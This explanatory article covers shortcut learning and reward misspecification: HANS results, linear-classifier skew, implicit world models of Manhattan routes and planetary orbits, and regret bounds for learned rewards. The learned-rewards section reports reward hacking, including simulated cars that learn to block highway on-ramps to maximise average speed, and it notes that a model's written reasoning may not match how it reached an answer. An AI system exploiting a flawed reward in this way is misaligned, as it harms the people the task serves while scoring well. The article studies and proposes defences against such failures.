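### Shortcuts in language tasks

A shortcut is a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. Suppose 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, and it scores the same on new photos from the same collection. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of models that detect fake news and sarcasm, found that text length was such a shortcut. The usual practice of training on 80% of a data set and testing on the other 20% can't reveal a shortcut because both parts contain it.

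A well-known example is the MultiNLI task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse thanked the driver" does not imply "The driver thanked the nurse", though both use the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models ignore the grammar and answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. In the MultiNLI training data, this rule was right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, an accuracy of 89%. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy over the 392,702 training pairs. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that the crowd workers who wrote the examples may have reused words to save effort.

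McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs. A challenge set tests cases in which a suspected shortcut fails. In HANS, the first sentence always contains all the words of the second, but the second follows from the first in only half the pairs. They tested four models, including BERT, a widely used language model that was right on 84% of MultiNLI. All four were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't follow, their accuracy was below 10% in most tests, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

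The pairs were also harder for people, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' errors.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data. BERT did very well on HANS after this, but its MultiNLI accuracy only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a developer who looked only at MultiNLI would have seen almost no difference between the two versions. The fix was incomplete. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences for which the right answer was yes. It may have learned a new shortcut, that the answer for passive sentences is no.

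Newer models do better on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, compared a newly trained BERT with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received no special training for the task:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82% |

BERT answered yes for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. GPT-4o follows the word-overlap rule less closely, although its training data may have included HANS, which has been public since 2019.

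Researchers can avoid that problem by altering questions themselves. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to graduate economics exam questions without changing the problem or its answer. Language models' accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, whether or not they reasoned step by step by default. If anything, the models rated the altered questions as easier than the originals.

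### Why training settles on shortcuts

Using the background helps a model if the animal's shape is sometimes unclear, but models also use it when shape alone would be enough. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose a class by the sign of the total. They call the two causes they identify geometric skew and statistical skew.

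Geometric skew arises because unusual shapes are more likely to appear in a large group than in a small one. Suppose the shape signal is 1 for a typical cow and 0.2 for a cow lying down, and the background signal is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The training data contain many cows on grass, some of them lying down, but only a few cows on sand, all standing. Camels are the mirror image, with negative shape signals and sand as the common background.

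Training for long enough leads a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that give every cow a total of at least 1 and every camel a total of at most −1. With shape alone, the weight must be 5 to get the cows that are lying down to 1. With the background, smaller weights are enough:

- Weight on shape: 5/3
- Weight on background: 2/3

A cow lying on grass gets 0.2 × 5/3 + 2/3 = 1, and a cow standing on sand gets 5/3 − 2/3 = 1. The classifier is right on all its training data. But a cow lying on sand gets 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier calls it a camel.

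Statistical skew can occur even when all the cows have the same shape signal, because developers stop training after a limited time. Suppose the shape signal is always 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of photos. Early in training, these photos push the weight on the background up much more strongly than the other 5% push it down. The table shows the weights under gradient descent with an exponential loss, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by a small step size.

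| Training time | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Background weight / shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The background weight never goes back down, and it matters less only because the shape weight keeps growing, very slowly. At time 100, the classifier labels every training photo correctly, but it would mislabel a cow on sand if the background signal were 2.7 times as strong as the shape signal.

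Nagarajan and colleagues also show that linear classifiers do not rely on the background in tasks where shape is sufficient and simple to learn, if neither skew is present. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they found both effects in neural networks trained on modified image data sets.

### Taxi routes without a map

A model may predict sequences well without learning the system that produces them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why the usual test, whether the model's next move is legal, can fail to detect this. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model has learned the rules if it is exactly right about which moves are legal after every possible sequence,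 but a model that is nearly always right may not have learned them.

They trained three neural networks on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. The first found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

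The researchers then checked whether each network's predictions were consistent with a single map. The compression test used pairs of routes to the same intersection with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both routes, and its score is the share of pairs for which it does. For the distinction test, the researchers took routes to different places and looked for continuations that are legal from one place but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real.

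| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a check, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone did not explain the faults in the network's map.

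The same study found that models don't always learn the wrong rule. A network trained on championship games of the board game Othello did poorly on both tests, while one trained on randomly generated games did well. Older tests had shown little difference between them. Random games and random walks include many positions that good players and drivers avoid, which probably makes it harder to do well without learning the rules.

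### Orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately in the 17th century, but Newton found the law of force behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, and its R² on new orbits was above 0.9999.

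A skill score doesn't reveal any problem either. One step ahead, the network's MSE was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ for predicting that the planet stays where it is. Its skill score was therefore about 0.9998, which means it had learned the deviation from this baseline almost perfectly.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five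 samples.

The specific formulas mean little, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when nothing simple fits. The comparison with the simple model was also uneven. In the main simulations, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network could hardly infer the mass from the orbit. To help, the researchers gave it two force values from each test system. In another experiment, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

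They also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a little data:

1. Choose the true state of the system, such as the position of the pieces on a board.
2. Invent a simple task in which the answer depends only on that state.
3. Train the model on a few examples of the task, then record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many invented tasks.
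5. Check whether the model tends to give the same answer to inputs with the same state and different answers to inputs with different states.

Othello networks that predicted legal moves almost perfectly did poorly on this probe. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, the result often had the wrong pieces but the same legal moves as the real board. The network had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not enough for tasks such as counting the pieces.

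The evidence on general-purpose language models is limited. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Learned rewards

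In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train a model of the reward on human judgements. They can test this reward model on new judgements, but optimising the policy then changes which actions occur. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a good test score only shows that the reward model is accurate on the data it was tested on.

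Suppose a system can take three actions. The second column shows how often each appears in the test data.

| Action | Share of test data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 49.9% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 8 |

The reward model is exactly right in 99.9% of cases, with an MAE of 0.008 and an MSE of 0.064. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses C and gets no true reward. Its regret (here, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy) is 6, the largest possible. If C were ten times rarer in the test data, the MSE would be a tenth as large but the regret would still be 6.

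If the reward model's error is at most c for every action, the regret is at most 2c, because the model can overrate the chosen action by at most c and underrate the best one by at most c. An average error gives a useful limit on regret only if the test data include every action often enough. If each action makes up at least a share q of the data, no single error can exceed RMSE/√q, so the regret is at most 2 × RMSE/√q. With the example's RMSE of 0.25, this limit is about 1.1 if every action has a share of at least 20%, but 16 if the rarest has a share of 0.1%. The second limit is too high to be useful, since the regret can't exceed 6.

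Another option is to limit how far the policy moves from the behaviour in the test data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound for a policy that takes only actions found in a known base policy:

Gain in true reward / σ ≥ (1/r) × [gain in learned reward / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Gains are measured relative to the base policy. The correlation between the true and learned rewards under the base policy is r, and their standard deviations are σ and σ̃. χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. If the new policy always takes one action, which the base policy takes a fraction q of the time, χ² is 1/q − 1.

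If the test data in the example come from the base policy, r is 0.88. The policy that always chooses B has a χ² of 1. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.31, and the actual gain is 0.51. The policy that always chooses C has a χ² of 999. The bound allows a loss of up to 5.99, and the actual loss is 5.49. Maximising the bound therefore leads to B, while maximising the learned reward leads to C.

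Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea in several simulations. In one, self-driving cars affected traffic on a highway, and the learned system was rewarded for average speed instead of total commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while other drivers waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward in four settings, where higher is better.

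| Setting | Base policy | Optimising the imperfect reward | The same, with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

These results use the penalty strength that worked best according to the true reward, which developers wouldn't normally know. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. The theorem guarantees that the true reward rises if the right-hand side is above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that any policy will improve on the base policy.

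Later work takes a similar approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) maximises a cautious lower bound on the true improvement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stops optimising early, which provably avoids harm if the developer knows a limit on how much the learned and true rewards differ in direction. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit is too low.

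Skalse and colleagues instead propose a better distance between reward functions. Suppose the true rewards of two actions are 0.01 and −0.01, and the learned rewards are swapped. The MSE is only 0.0004, but the learned rewards rank the wrong action higher. Their distance puts both functions into a standard form before comparing them, so functions that rank all policies the same way have a distance of zero. It gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. But computing it requires the true reward, so it is more useful for research on reward learning than for checking a system whose true reward nobody can write down.

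### Does the wrong rule matter in familiar use?

If a model is used only on cases like those in its test set, a wrong rule may do no harm. A taxi company that wants the shortest route on open streets gets it 97% of the time from the first Manhattan network. Someone who knows nothing about force can still use Kepler's laws to predict accurately where a planet will be. A user who needs only these predictions has little reason to choose a model that has learned more.

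Small changes in how a model is used can matter a lot. Vafa and colleagues tested the Manhattan networks with detours, replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Turns replaced | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
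| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The two networks perform equally well without detours, so a test on ordinary routes gives the company no reason to prefer one, and it would discover the difference when a road closed.

In reinforcement learning, the argument is weaker still, because optimisation itself moves the system away from the test data, even if the developer never puts the system to a new use. The argument also fails for a scientist who wants to learn the law of force from a model rather than predict orbits.

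### Which tests can settle the question

More test cases from the same source make the average error more precise, but they don't help if the source hardly ever produces cases that would expose the wrong rule. Errors on ordinary test cases can sometimes point to the wrong rule. Oubari (2026), in *Structured Extrema Errors in Classical Surrogates for Viscous Burgers*, examined models that predict how a simulated fluid moves. Points near peaks and troughs made up 24% of the data but 40% of the largest 5% of errors. For two of the four models, further tests suggested that the models smoothed the flow too little, a specific mistake about the physics. The mistake could be detected because it was already causing visible errors on the test set.

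A challenge set is more direct because it contains cases where the right rule and a suspected shortcut give different answers. But a low score doesn't always mean that the model uses that shortcut. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared how six language models solved original maths problems and altered versions. Accuracy was lower on the hard altered versions than on the simple ones, but the models' methods also changed more on the hard versions, so they had not simply reused the old method.

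Changing one feature at a time gives stronger evidence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest shortcuts and rewrite the text without them, while a second model checks that the meaning is the same. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the answer linked to the shortcut, it was using the shortcut. Of ten features linked to particular answers in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. On a sentiment task, the method found no shortcuts in use, and retraining to remove the suspected ones did not help. A feature can therefore be linked to an answer in the data without the model relying on it.

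When a language model explains its answers, researchers can also check the explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses a judge to look for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote for contest and research-level problems. This method can catch a correct answer with a bad argument, but it can't detect when a model's written argument differs from the way it found the answer.

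Looking inside a model has a similar limit, because a model can contain information that it does not use consistently. A simple program could read the current intersection from the internal activity of the Manhattan networks more than 90% of the time, yet the networks often treated two routes to the same intersection differently.

A model that passes one of these tests may still have learned a wrong rule that also passes it. When the true rule is known and there are few possible inputs, researchers can settle the question by checking every one. Otherwise, they can test the new inputs most likely to come up in the intended use, such as closed roads for a route planner. For a learned reward, that means running the policy optimised for it and measuring the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that this is expensive and that a bad result may come from the optimisation rather than the reward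 model.
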